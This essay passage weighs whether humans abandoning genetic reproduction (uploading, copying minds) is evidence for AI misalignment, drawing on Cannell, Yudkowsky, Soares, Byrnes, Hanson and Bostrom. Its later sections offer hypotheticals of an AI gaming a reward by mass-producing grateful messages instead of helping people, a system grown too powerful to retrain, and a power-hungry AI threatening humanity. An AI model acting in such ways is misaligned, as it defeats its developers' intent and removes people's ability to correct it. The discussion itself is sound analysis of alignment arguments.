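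### Escape velocity

A commenter on Cannell's essay argued that natural selection still acts on humans and favours those who want children, so any pleasure that lowers fitness will eventually lose its appeal.

Another participant rejected this defence, replying that the loop has accidentally produced something smarter than itself that wants other things, changes much faster, and looks close to "total escape velocity". Once it escapes, the participant argued, continued training can't correct it. In an exchange with Cannell, the same participant granted that selection might make humans reliably want to spread their genes if it had much more time. But its time and tries are limited, and humanity looked likely to leave biology long before the descendants of sperm donors took over the gene pool.

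The repopulation model supports this point about time. Even if no children leave the group, 5% of humanity needs two centuries to recover, and a civilisation able to replace everyone's cells could change a great deal in two decades. But however fast the technology changes, the refusers can take a thousand years to recover, provided they go on having children, keep most of them in the group, and hold on to somewhere to live.

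The defender of selection answered that nobody looks close to escaping it, because competition continues under any technology. Even AI systems and alien civilisations would be subject to survival of the fittest, and whoever spreads fastest would fill the future, whatever they are made of. The commenter cited *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander's essay about how competition can force everyone to give up things they value.

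The other participant replied that this concedes the argument, because competition between machines is not biological evolution, and descendants governed by it would have escaped the process that made us. That is correct as far as human genes go. The continuing competition that was supposed to save the refusers doesn't favour genes as such, and could just as well favour minds that copy themselves in minutes. Those minds might wipe out the refusers by taking the land and energy they need.

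## How digital minds would reproduce

Once a mind runs on a computer, making another takes only a second machine and a copying program, with no egg, sperm or genome involved. The new mind starts out as an adult with the first one's skills and memories. If copying became the usual way to make new people, human genes could dwindle even if nobody opposed them.

### From a brain to a program

According to the essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, uploading a woman would mean solving two problems. Engineers would have to scan her brain to record which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. They would also have to learn how neurons and their connections work in general, so that a program could calculate what each scanned part would do next. They could then run the program and connect it to a robotic or simulated body.

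The most detailed scanning methods work only on dead tissue. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice under an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

A digital copy of a person would have to do more than talk like her. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it only matches a brain's behaviour, and an emulation if it produces that behaviour through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent a memory. An emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

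Researchers are a long way from emulating a person. The largest complete wiring diagram, announced in September 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 500,000 times as many, and Januszewski and Jain say that modelling it remains out of reach. The largest piece of human brain imaged in comparable detail measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

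A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a working model needs. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head and feeds, and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article on the demonstration in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how much such models assume. In a 2024 model from Kristin Scott's group at Berkeley, the map supplies the wiring and the number of contacts between each pair of cells. A separate program guesses from the microscope images which chemical each contact uses. The model gives every neuron the same firing threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

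The Berkeley model still makes testable predictions. When the researchers switch on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spreads through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They tested such predictions by using light to activate the same cells in live flies, and some were right and others were wrong.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a neuron-by-neuron simulation of the entire mouse cortex in a resting state. But Zanichelli and colleagues note that models of larger brains have to infer their wiring, because nobody has a complete map to copy. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Recording nearly all of an animal's neurons at once would help modellers check their work, but no one has yet recorded more than 90% in any animal.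 Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, acknowledges that no one has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

Some projects now aim to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, which is less than an upload. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that Stanford scientists plan to collect data for theirs over five years, and that doubts remain about whether it is feasible or useful. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* (The Brighter Side) describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, whose team thinks measurement is a greater barrier than computing. The reviewers expect human twins to combine detailed maps of small regions with statistics and ordinary brain scans. Most of the individual connections in such a twin would be guesses,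 so it presumably couldn't hold the person's memories.

### Moravec's patient

Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article he adapted from *Mind Children*, imagines a way of uploading in which the patient stays awake during the surgery. A robot surgeon rests its hand on the exposed brain, measures the top few millimetres, writes a program that models this layer and compares the program's signals with the real ones. The patient then presses a button that lets the program take over from the tissue for a moment. If she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the change permanent, removes the layer and moves down to the next. Eventually the skull is empty and the body dies. The program wakes up in a new body, and its owner can speed it up, store it as a backup or run it on two machines at once.

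Moravec also explained why such a person might stop needing her genes. In passages from *Mind Children* collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he observes that when a person dies, her genes usually survive in her children and relatives, but much of what she has learned is lost. Uploading reverses this, since her memories survive while the only working copies of her genes are in relatives who still have biological bodies.

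Moravec argues more broadly that culture, meaning everything people learn from one another and record outside their bodies, has always depended on humans, who need genes. He expects machines to become able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture could then continue without people, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He calls this a genetic takeover.

Some scholars of cultural evolution doubt that culture can ever become independent of genes. On Memetics' *An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover* describes a paper that used the Price equation and concluded that cultural evolution does not become independent. This is plausible as long as living brains carry the culture, because genes build those brains and people who readily adopt ruinous customs leave fewer descendants. The reasoning doesn't apply to uploads or self-maintaining robots, which would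 not need anyone's genes to build them.

Moravec thinks genetic engineering wouldn't save genes either. He calls a genetically improved superhuman "just a second-rate kind of robot" because protein works only within a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and neurons switch less than a thousand times per second. If he is right, the best artificial body would be far better than the best repaired human one, which the DNA replacement argument left uncertain. But he was writing about thinking faster and travelling through space, which matter less to most parents than a child's health.

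### Copies for wages

Moravec's uploads copy themselves for safety and adventure. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, added a commercial reason, which could produce far more copies. He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is indifferent to having copies. Someone offers to pay for one, and she might agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living. The copy would start without her home, spouse or job, but it could earn a lawyer's wages once it found work. It could even borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

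Suppose, for example, that upload lawyers earn $100,000 a year and each spends $10,000 on power, hardware and loan repayments. One considers life worth living only if she has at least $50,000 left after these costs, while another needs only $5,000. Both make copies at first, and the extra lawyers push wages down. The first stops copying when pay reaches $60,000, but the second continues until it reaches $15,000. By then most contract lawyers are copies of her. Hanson's argument requires only a few uploads as willing as she is to copy themselves for low pay, provided there are too many of them to agree on keeping wages high.

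This process selects for values as well as skills. Uploads who dislike copying themselves become a smaller share of the population. Those who copy themselves just for pleasure are numerous for a while but then fall behind, because they spend money on copies that don't earn enough. Hanson expects the most successful lineages to be those that get the best long-term return on their spending, whether on copies, training or rest. Investors would speed this up by lending to capable people with the most "extreme and pliable values", who are the most likely to repay.

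Hanson thinks the wish for children may be the hardest value to change in uploads, but he doubts they would have many. Early uploading technology probably couldn't build a baby's brain from scratch, or scan a child's brain and model its development. Even if later technology could, a child would need years of care and education, while a copy of a trained adult could start work at once. So uploads who spent their money on children would lose ground to those who spent it on copies. Hanson tells readers who don't want to be copied widely to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage".

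Hanson's uploads may want children as much as anyone today and still have few because of what competition rewards. The parents Yudkowsky and Soares describe instead give up genetic children because something better is available.

The argument depends on uploads arriving before AI systems that can do the same work. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his 2016 book of that name, Hanson defended this order with estimates from researchers who had worked in AI for at least 20 years. They typically thought that the field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities in 20 years, which implied two to four more centuries. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, which has only reached the fruit fly. If AI systems do most paid work before anyone can upload, employers would have little reason to pay for copies of a human lawyer. In his 1994 essay, Hanson expected the upload era to end once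 human-level AI could run on hardware that cost about as much as the hardware for uploads.

Hanson thought governments might forbid uploading or copying, but that without worldwide agreement some country would eventually allow it. He preferred to tax uploads and copies and give the proceeds to people who lost their wages.

### Doubling every month

Suppose an upload copies herself once a month, and every copy does the same. After a year there would be 4,096 of her, and after 33 months about 8.6 billion, slightly more than the number of people alive today. Over the same period, 415 million refusers with three children per couple would grow by about 4%, to 432 million.

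The monthly doubling could not last long. If each copy needed one kilowatt of power, 8.6 billion of them would use about two and a half times as much electricity as the world now generates. From then on, copies could multiply only as fast as someone built power stations and computer factories. But slower copying would still outpace birth. Uploads who doubled every two years would multiply about 16,000-fold in the 28 years those refusers take to grow by half, and even doubling every ten years would multiply them sevenfold.

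These sums don't show that anyone would make the copies, since someone has to want each one and pay for it.

### Whether evolution would stop

Moravec believed that culture would "break free of its limiting Darwinian roots" once machines could think as well as people. Hanson instead predicted that cheap copying would make Darwinian evolution a powerful force in human history again.

The biologist Richard Lewontin listed conditions for natural selection that don't require DNA. Individuals have to vary, some have to survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring have to resemble their parents in the traits that make the difference. Uploads could meet all three. People who upload themselves already differ, copies closely resemble their originals, and some people would make more copies than others. If one upload's lineage doubled every month and another's every two months, the faster lineage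 would make up 98.5% of the two after a year. This would be natural selection, just as the spread of gene A on the island is, but whole minds would spread instead of genes.

Uploads would inherit more than biological children do. A woman who learns Portuguese and becomes more cautious with age can't pass either change to a child through her genes, but a digital copy of her made afterwards would start with both. Selection among uploads can therefore act on any change that experience makes to a person.

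New variation could be scarcer. Computers can check a copy against its original and correct any errors, so copying by itself would produce hardly any differences. Once the fastest lineage had taken over, selection could act on little except changes in its members since they were copied. Hanson expects the same for values, with a quick sorting among the first uploads and then change only as fast as people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Change could speed up again if engineers learned to edit minds.

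In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich think that meeting Lewontin's conditions shows very little. They are answering Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued that selection would make advanced AI systems selfish and hungry for power. In their view, evolution is less Darwinian when innovations pass freely between lineages and when intelligent designers decide what to change. Both would be true of Moravec's uploads, which would trade memories and skills and rewrite parts of their own programs. An upload with a mathematician's skills and a friend's memories would have no clear line of descent.

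Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with domestication, because people choose which systems to keep and copy, and can choose docile ones. They accept that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Uploads fall somewhere between these cases. A government that licensed every copy would act like a breeder, but an upload wouldn't have to evolve a wish to survive or to have descendants, because natural selection already gave her ancestors both.

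The philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) warns that evolution could go on producing complex and intelligent organisations while gradually eliminating everything people care about. In one of his scenarios, some uploads hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised programs that do it better, and competition forces the rest to follow until the economy is thriving but nobody in it is conscious. In another, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, love, games and art helped our ancestors survive or find mates, but they may not help a copied worker earn enough to pay for her hardware.

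Hanson's uploads give up frills too, but he expects them to value their lives even if those lives are hard. The disagreement is partly about whether enjoyment makes people better workers. Competition will preserve a lawyer's laughter with her colleagues if it improves her work, but not if an unconscious program can draft equally good contracts for less money. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to say which is more likely. Bostrom thought that unrestrained competition might or might not be safe, and that the only sure protection could be a single authority powerful enough to control how minds reproduce. Even that authority would protect human genes only if whoever ran it wanted to keep them.

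### A genome in the luggage

An uploaded woman could easily keep a digital copy of her genome. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulated mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons took the same, a running human brain would need roughly 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes. Both copies of her genome would fit into about 1.6 gigabytes, around a millionth as much. Deleting them would therefore free almost no memory, even for the most thrifty uploads Hanson describes.

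Storing her genome file takes few resources, but using it takes many. The program runs the same with or without the file, because her genes did their work when her brain was growing. Engineers might consult it once to see which versions of certain receptors her neurons had, since electron microscopes show few such molecules. A court could use it to prove that she was someone's aunt. After that, it would have only sentimental value.

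An uploaded woman who kept a file of her genome could use it to have a biological child. In 2010 biologists built a whole bacterial genome from a computer file and used it to control a living cell. Nobody has done this with a human genome, which is roughly 3,000 times as long, but a civilisation able to upload people might manage it. She would also need a partner's genome, an egg cell to put the DNA in, and a woman or a machine to carry the pregnancy. Uploading would therefore not make her sterile. If few uploads had genetic children, it would be because they didn't want them enough, or couldn't afford them while competing with people who copied themselves.

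Rich uploads wouldn't have to compete. Hanson expects total wealth to grow enormously, so somebody who owned shares in companies that lent to uploads could stop working, refuse to make copies and live almost indefinitely. She might have her first child at 200. A few million people like her could keep passing on human genes, though they would be a tiny share of all minds.

### Copies, children and machines

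The term "digital descendants" can refer to very different beings. Of these, a copy of an upload is closest to its human original. It has her memories up to the moment of copying, and it might think of her parents as its own.

Uploads might also have children who begin life on a computer. A program could combine half of each parent's stored genome and simulate a baby growing from the result, cell by cell. The child would then inherit traits from both families through its genes, as children do now. This is far beyond current technology, and it would probably take much more computing than running an adult mind. A program that needs less computing could assemble a child from parts of the parents' minds, much as Moravec expected people to merge chosen memories. It could model the child's eyes on its grandmother's from family photographs, without using a genome.

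An AI system trained on human writing has no particular human parent, because it gets its language and much of its knowledge from millions of people. Its developers contribute little more of themselves than anyone else does. Some people may take pride in such machines, but the woman who wanted a child with her mother's eyes would hardly accept one as her own. A system trained on her family's letters and diaries would be closer to what she wanted, though it would be a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition.

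| Digital descendant | Memories and skills | Temperament and looks | Parent's genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of an upload | all, up to the moment of copying | temperament the same; looks a matter of choice | a file at most |
| Child simulated from two genomes | none, apart from what the parents teach | inherited as in any family | half of each parent's, in use |
| Child assembled from parents' minds | whichever ones the parents choose | whatever the parents choose | a file at most |
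| AI trained on a family's letters and diaries | what they wrote down | an imitation of their style | none |
| AI trained on human writing in general | shared human knowledge, no one's own memories | no particular person's | none |

Of these descendants, only the child simulated from two genomes would still develop from human genes, and it is probably the one that uploads would have the least economic reason to create. The AI systems at the bottom of the table inherit the least from any one parent, but they are the only ones that exist today.

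## Whether a forecast about humans can be evidence

Nobody has yet uploaded a person or had a child without DNA, so the claim that humans would give up genetic reproduction is a prediction. Its defenders use it to support a conclusion about AI. Cannell objects that an event can't support a conclusion until it has happened.

### Only what has happened

In the discussion under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell caricatures the pessimists as reasoning that human brains haven't shown any misalignment yet but soon will because doom is coming, so evolution failed at alignment, and therefore doom is likely. He calls this reasoning circular and says that "for rational minds, evidence is strictly historical".

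Cannell appeals to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning from observations. It starts with every theory that can be written as a computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. As observations come in, it discards the programs that conflict with them. The remaining programs predict what will happen next, but those predictions never change the programs' weights. He warns that a mind that learned from its own predictions would soon lose touch with reality.

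Cannell applied the rule strictly in his dialogue with TekhneMakre, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. TekhneMakre had argued that humans develop technology for their own reasons, that technology makes them powerful, and that there are "temporarily" more copies of human DNA as a result. He thought one should judge what humans want by what they do once they no longer need to pursue power as a means to something else. Cannell replied that TekhneMakre was assuming his conclusion by saying "temporarily", and that everything is temporary on a long enough timescale.

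Cannell has a strong argument about the past. For some 10,000 years, people have reshaped the world to suit what their brains want rather than to maximise their genetic fitness. If those two aims were badly mismatched, the human population should have suffered. Instead it grew enormously, so the mismatch has done little damage so far. TekhneMakre is right that people didn't invent farming or vaccines to multiply their DNA, but parents did want their children to survive, and that wish explains much of the growth. But past growth doesn't limit how much damage the same wishes could do once parents can have healthy children without DNA.

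Patel made a milder point in his interview with Yudkowsky. He said that neither of them knew how parents would respond to DNA replacement, so they should start from what they could see. People already live in conditions very unlike those they evolved in, and they still have children. Patel called this evidence for hope.

### The calendar

Speaking in the spring of 2023, Yudkowsky answered that by this reasoning nobody should expect a calendar ever to show 2024, because none had in the 13.8 billion years of the universe. Patel said that there were very strong reasons to expect the new year, and that human preferences were less predictable than dates. Yudkowsky agreed that they were somewhat less predictable, then asked whether Patel thought people would stop wanting food, children and status when 2024 arrived. Patel didn't think so. He doubted only that we could predict from today's preferences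 what people would choose in a situation that had never occurred.

A forecast can be reasonable even when it concerns something that has never happened. The year 2024 had never occurred before, but it was easy to predict because calendars follow a rule that had worked every year, and no other rule gave a different answer. Parents' behaviour also follows some well-tested rules. Parents go to great lengths for their children's health, and couples who can have a genetic child rarely choose to adopt or use a donor instead. Until now parents have usually been able to follow both rules at once. DNA replacement would force them to choose, and we can't learn which rule they would follow from past cases in which the rules agreed. Yudkowsky is therefore right that people may reason beyond their data, but this forecast is far less secure than a date, as Patel argues.

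### Plans as observations

One commenter thought Cannell had a very odd idea of evidence. If developers looked inside an AI system and found it plotting to kill them, the commenter argued, that would be strong evidence for Soares's fears even though the developers were still alive. Cannell agreed that observing an AI system's mental states would count as evidence. He objected only to predicting that the system will kill people and then treating that prediction as new evidence. The commenter replied that transhumanists' announced plans were observations too.

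After this exchange, both sides accept that present intentions are observations, and the remaining disagreement is about how much they reveal. Intentions inside an AI system are hard to observe. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that researchers couldn't catch models "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts, which left them with theoretical arguments that only some people found compelling. Humans can say what they intend, though they may be wrong about themselves or fail to follow through.

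TekhneMakre reported that he feels revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up entirely of copies of himself, and that he hopes and plans for an end to the system in which copies of DNA multiply. He insisted that "stated and felt intentions" are historical evidence about what people intend. That answers the charge of circularity, but his plans are much weaker evidence about humanity than a plot would be about an AI system. A plot matters because the system might carry it out alone, with terrible consequences for everyone, while TekhneMakre can give up only his own genes and other people can still have children.

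Another commenter took little comfort in humans' present success, comparing evolution's position to ours if we had switched on a superintelligent AI and it hadn't killed us yet. A third wanted Cannell to show that human drives would stay tied to fitness however powerful humans became. Cannell replied that the dangers the third commenter listed were all speculation about the future.

Byrnes agreed with Cannell that humans today are clearly not failing catastrophically to spread their genes, but he thought "the jury is still out" on the future. If humans eventually uploaded their minds and stopped using DNA, he wrote, that would be an example of a mind wanting something closely tied to its training goal and still ending up far from that goal. Cannell answered, "Maybe? But that hasn't happened yet." This doesn't address Byrnes's conditional claim, which can be true whether or not anyone ever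 uploads.

### What the forecast adds

We can calculate how much evidence a conditional like this provides while nobody knows whether humans will abandon their genes. Let F be the claim that they will, and let H be the more general claim that, as options widen, drives shaped by selection detach from the outcomes they evolved to promote. A character in *The Standard Analogy* gives an example of H, arguing that parental love is already much less closely linked to inclusive fitness in industrial societies than it was where humans evolved.

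Suppose that H has a 70% chance of being true if F is true, and a 30% chance if F is false. The first figure is below 100% because humans might abandon their genes for some other reason, such as competition among uploads who still want children. The second is above zero because drives could detach in general even though humans never got the technology, or happened to care about descent more than most minds would. The probability of H is then:

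P(H) = 0.7 × P(F) + 0.3 × (1 − P(F))

If P(F) is 0.5, P(H) is 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5. If meeting a group of keen transhumanists leads someone to raise P(F) to 0.52, P(H) becomes 0.364 + 0.144, or about 0.51. If a large and careful study found that ordinary parents would give up their genetic link for nothing in return, P(F) might rise to 0.9, and P(H) would then be 0.66.

| P(F): humans abandon their genes | P(H): selected drives detach as options widen |
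|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 1.00 (it has happened) | 0.70 |

With these numbers, each ten-point rise in P(F) raises P(H) by four points. Even seeing the last human gene disappear would raise P(H) only to 0.7. The figures are invented, and a pessimist might prefer 0.95 and 0.2, but whatever the figures, P(H) changes only because of the observations that changed P(F). Someone who announces a 90% forecast without any new observations has given us no reason to change our view of H.

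A forecast can be evidence only for people who know less than the forecaster, as a doctor's prognosis is for her patient. But Yudkowsky and Soares have no private information about how parents would respond to DNA replacement, so their readers can weigh the same facts.

It is also easy to count the same observation twice. Suppose a pessimist cites the study of parents to raise F to 0.9, which brings H to 0.66. If she then cites the same study as direct evidence that people's drives have diverged from fitness, and gives it the same weight as before, the odds on H rise from about 1.9:1 to about 3.8:1. Her probability for H is now 79%, although she has no new evidence.

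The formula works only for observations that bear on H through F. Widespread contraception bears on H directly, because it already shows people's wants leading them away from fitness, and it would still show this if humans kept their genes forever. For such observations, one should estimate H first and then work out what it implies for F. Using the observation to estimate F and then F to estimate H understates the evidence, and using both routes counts it twice.

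### When the circle closes

The reasoning becomes circular when somebody believes F because of H. Imagine a researcher whose general theory of trained minds makes her 60% confident in H. If H is true, the numbers above give F a 70% chance, and if H is false, a 30% chance. She can properly conclude that F is 54% likely:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

But then she reasons that humans will probably abandon their genes, and that this confirms her theory. If she treats F as though she had observed it, her confidence in H rises from 60% to 78%. That raises her estimate of F to 61%, and repeating the mistake raises her confidence in H to 89%, then 95%, though she has observed nothing new. This is the runaway feedback that Cannell warned about. If she had weighed both possibilities, that humans abandon their genes and that they don't, her confidence in H would have stayed at 60%.

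Cannell's charge applies to one version of the pessimists' case. One commenter's list of possible endings for evolution starts with misaligned AI wiping out humanity and the rest of the biosphere, which the commenter called a catastrophic failure for evolution. Anyone who uses that ending to argue that AI will be misaligned is assuming their conclusion.

The charge of circularity doesn't fit the DNA replacement offer. Yudkowsky expects parents to accept it because they want healthy children, and because he and Patel would both accept it. TekhneMakre expects humans to end up with few genes because of the goals they now state. Neither prediction relies on a theory of AI. The participant whom Cannell caricatured objected to being misrepresented and said that good futures would probably leave DNA behind too. These forecasts may be wrong, and the observations behind them are thin, but they aren't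 circular.

One reader turned the accusation on Cannell. If the danger from AI is real, the reader argued, humans are doing a bad job of securing their survival, so calling them a success assumes the danger isn't real. This is unfair to Cannell's claim about the past, which would still be true if everyone died tomorrow. He also wrote that humans are on course to be the most successful species ever "if current trends continue", but added that this was another story. The objection would be fair against anyone who treated today's population as the final measure of evolution's success.

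### Two worlds

Near the end of the discussion in *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date*, the pessimist with the transhumanist acquaintances named the two possible worlds mentioned earlier. In World A, human drives serve genetic fitness only under conditions like those of the past. In World B, they keep serving it even when people can upload their minds and build virtual worlds. The pessimist thought we probably live in World A, guessed that Cannell would choose World B, and asked what anyone could observe now to tell which world we live in.

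Cannell answered that ancestral conditions ended about 10,000 years ago and that the human population has exploded since then. How much this favours World B depends on when the drives would fail in World A. Suppose we give each world a 50% probability and divide World A's 50 percentage points equally among five versions, in which the drives fail with farming, with cities, with modern industry and medicine, with reliable contraception, or only with uploading and rewritten cells. Population growth rules out the first three. Today's low birth rates leave the contraception version open, and the last has not been tested. World A keeps 20 points against World B's 50, so its probability falls to 29%.

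That is a substantial shift, but few pessimists expected the drives to fail with farming. Someone who had put 45 of World A's 50 percentage points on contraception and uploading would still give World A 47%. Cannell's evidence counts strongly against the view that any departure from the savanna would be fatal, but it hardly affects Yudkowsky's view, because he always said that the decisive offer had yet to be made.

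Cannell's other historical evidence, the lack of ruins left by intelligent species that stopped breeding, is weaker. A commenter pointed out several possible explanations for it. Intelligent species may rarely stop breeding. Intelligence may be so rare that Earth never had another clever species to lose. Or intelligent species may usually leave biology altogether, in which case the only such transition to see is the one we are going through. Only the first explanation favours Cannell. He acknowledged a related difficulty, that humans would probably not be here to ask the question if such failures were too common.

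Other observations are available now. Most come from the two threads.

| Observation | World it favours | Why it isn't decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Richer and better-educated people tend to have fewer children | A | Selection might still favour those who want more |
| Few men are keen to donate sperm | A | They may want only children they can raise |
| Many rich people spend their money on yachts, not offspring | A | They may already have the family they want |
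| Most people racing to build superhuman AI aren't trying to have more descendants | A | People in World B wouldn't need to aim at fitness either |
| Transhumanists say they will leave their bodies | A | They are few and may not do it |
| Some people go to extremes to father children, even committing crimes | B | A large population would contain some in either world |
| Elon Musk has a great many children without apparently aiming at fitness | B | He is one man, and could have had far more through sperm banks |
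| Patients undergo hard treatment to keep a genetic link to their child | B | Nobody offered them a large benefit for giving it up |

The pessimist seems right that the existence of people who deliberately maximise their offspring is weak evidence for World B. But several pieces of evidence for World A overlap. Small families, unused sperm banks and yachts are largely one observation, that people who are free to choose mostly want a few children and a pleasant life. Counting it three times overstates the case for World A, much as the pessimist with the study of parents overestimated H.

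Nobody in the thread proposed a test. A good test would produce different results in the two worlds, which most of the entries in the table barely do. The clinic that offered parents equally healthy children with and without their genes would be a much better test, even as a hypothetical survey question. Another would be to record whether fertile couples begin to choose donors as clinics get better at predicting which donors' children will be healthy. If many couples chose donors while they could still have had a healthy child of their own, that would be hard to explain in World B.

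Byrnes has since made an argument that doesn't need the forecast. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he imagines a demigod called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted each of them to have high inclusive fitness. She tests her design in Africa, where it works, and returns in 2025. She finds people taking Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them, Adderall because they dislike their attention spans, and hormones to prevent pregnancy. She gave them a taste for novelty so that they would explore the land around them, and they now satisfy it indoors with video games.

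Byrnes's argument depends only on Ev's surprise at things that have already happened, so Cannell can't dismiss it as speculation. It doesn't matter whether she would mind if humans swapped DNA for another molecule. The argument supports a more modest conclusion than the abandonment claim does, which is that a designer who tests minds in one setting may be badly wrong about what those minds will do in another.

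Even that much may not carry over to AI, since *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* describes how the same causes could play different roles in evolution and in AI training. Byrnes describes himself as "radically uncertain" about what future humanity will be like, if it exists at all, even though he has watched a great deal of human behaviour and can examine at least his own mind.

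## What the case implies for AI

If the forecast is right, hardly anyone will carry human genes a few centuries from now. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be bad news for anyone training an AI system. In their analogy, developers correspond to natural selection, and the values developers hope to instil correspond to genes.

### Kindness with nobody to receive it

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI system that cares about kindness in roughly the way people care about genetic fitness. It would value things that accompanied kindness during its training. They expect it eventually to invent ways to get those things without kindness, much as birth control and children without DNA can give people what they want without genetic fitness. It would then be pursuing "a pointless shadow of what any human would wish or intend".

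Suppose a company gives its AI system a high score whenever a user thanks it. Thanks usually follow real help, so the system comes to value grateful messages, and it helps people as long as only people can write them. Later it becomes able to run simple programs that produce grateful messages by the billion. By its standards, these programs are better than users, who reply slowly and sometimes complain. It stops helping anyone and gets more grateful messages than ever.

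Developers can't easily tell in advance which of these accompaniments a system will come to value. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes another passage from the book's online material, about teaching an AI system to paint a barn red. The system might end up liking smooth movements of its arm, bright colours or approving looks from the owner. A system with any of these wants would paint the barn, but its behaviour would differ greatly depending on which want it had if it gained the power to do whatever it liked.

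In a 2022 post on fitness, Soares argued that people who gave up their genes wouldn't feel they had made a mistake, and that few of us would obey natural selection's wishes even if it had any. He expects a powerful AI system to see humans in much the same way. Our wishes are muddled, so the system could find one reading of them that ruled out its plans and another that allowed them, and it wouldn't much care which was right. Explaining what its developers had meant wouldn't help, just as explaining evolution to couples doesn't persuade them to stop using contraception.

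Unlike natural selection, humans can object, and they can do so while an AI system is still weak enough to retrain. But once the system is too powerful to retrain, objecting helps only if its goals already include doing as we ask.

The comparison also leaves open whether people would be in the position of the genes or of the children. Parents who accept DNA replacement give up their genes for the sake of children they love, and the children benefit. If training happened to produce a system that loved people as parents love children, it might lose all interest in its scores and still look after us. But parents choose the replacement on the child's behalf, and a system that loved us this way might likewise remake us into healthier and more cheerful beings without asking, discarding something we valued as much as Tekofsky values her bloodline.

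### How much has to survive

Cannell draws the opposite lesson from human history. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* uses a scale on which only extinction scores 0 and a typical great ape species scores 1, which puts humans above 10,000. He argues that if AI development went the same way, we would get slightly misaligned systems that left humanity far better off.

Cannell accuses Soares of criticising one detail of selection's design while ignoring the result. Selection could succeed without each person promoting their own genes, because people had several overlapping drives, and failures in many individuals, even most, did no harm to the species. Cannell would likewise judge AI by what happens to humanity, not by whether every system has flawless goals. This redundancy works for humans because they differ and fail in different ways. A company may run millions of copies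 of one AI system, and if the copies share a flaw, they have no diversity to make up for it.

The two sides judge today's population by different standards, and those standards would also lead them to disagree about the future. Suppose a typical great ape species has 400,000 members, which fits Cannell's figure, and a future civilisation could support a trillion people if it chose to.

| People still carrying human genes | Against a great ape species | Against today | Against the possible trillion |
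|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 25,000 times as many | 120% | 1% |
| 5 million | 12.5 times as many | 0.06% | 0.0005% |
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Ten billion people would be more than have ever been alive at once, and Cannell would call that a triumph. Soares compares the outcome with what was possible, and by that measure 99% of the value is missing.

The right comparison for AI depends on what people want from the future. Suppose an AI system left us the Earth, kept us safe and took the rest of the galaxy for purposes that meant nothing to us. Someone who mainly wants long and pleasant lives for the people now alive would lose almost nothing. Someone who thinks the future matters mainly because it could hold a vast number of good lives would consider this nearly as bad as extinction. That disagreement is about ethics, so evidence about evolution can't settle it.

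If humans did abandon genetic reproduction, however, the outcome would be near the bottom of the table, and selection would have failed even by Cannell's standard, unless he counted genomes inside simulations. His argument that selection has succeeded therefore can't show that the abandonment forecast would be harmless for AI if it were correct. It gives him a reason to doubt the forecast and a fair reply to anyone who says that selection has already failed.

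Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the hope that an AI system might care about us slightly. They accept that a few systems may do so if developers build many varied ones. Such a system might spend nearly all its resources on something pointless and keep a few people on a small preserve. In the supplement, they call this a very bad plan even if it worked, and they expect a far worse outcome.

The acceptance model shows why a small amount of care could matter. A parent with a small w still chose to repair a child's genes when a complete rewrite offered little more. Likewise, an AI system that could use all the Sun's light would lose only about one part in two billion by leaving the Earth its share. It would do so if it valued our survival at more than that fraction of everything it could do with all the light.

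But this works only if the system cares about actual people. The system that values grateful messages could produce them on one computer and would have no reason to spare us any sunlight. A system that did care about people might still not control what happened to them. Harms points out that even if nearly all very powerful AI systems were aligned, a single power-hungry one could threaten everybody with a weapon such as an engineered organism.

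### Breeding for the right answer

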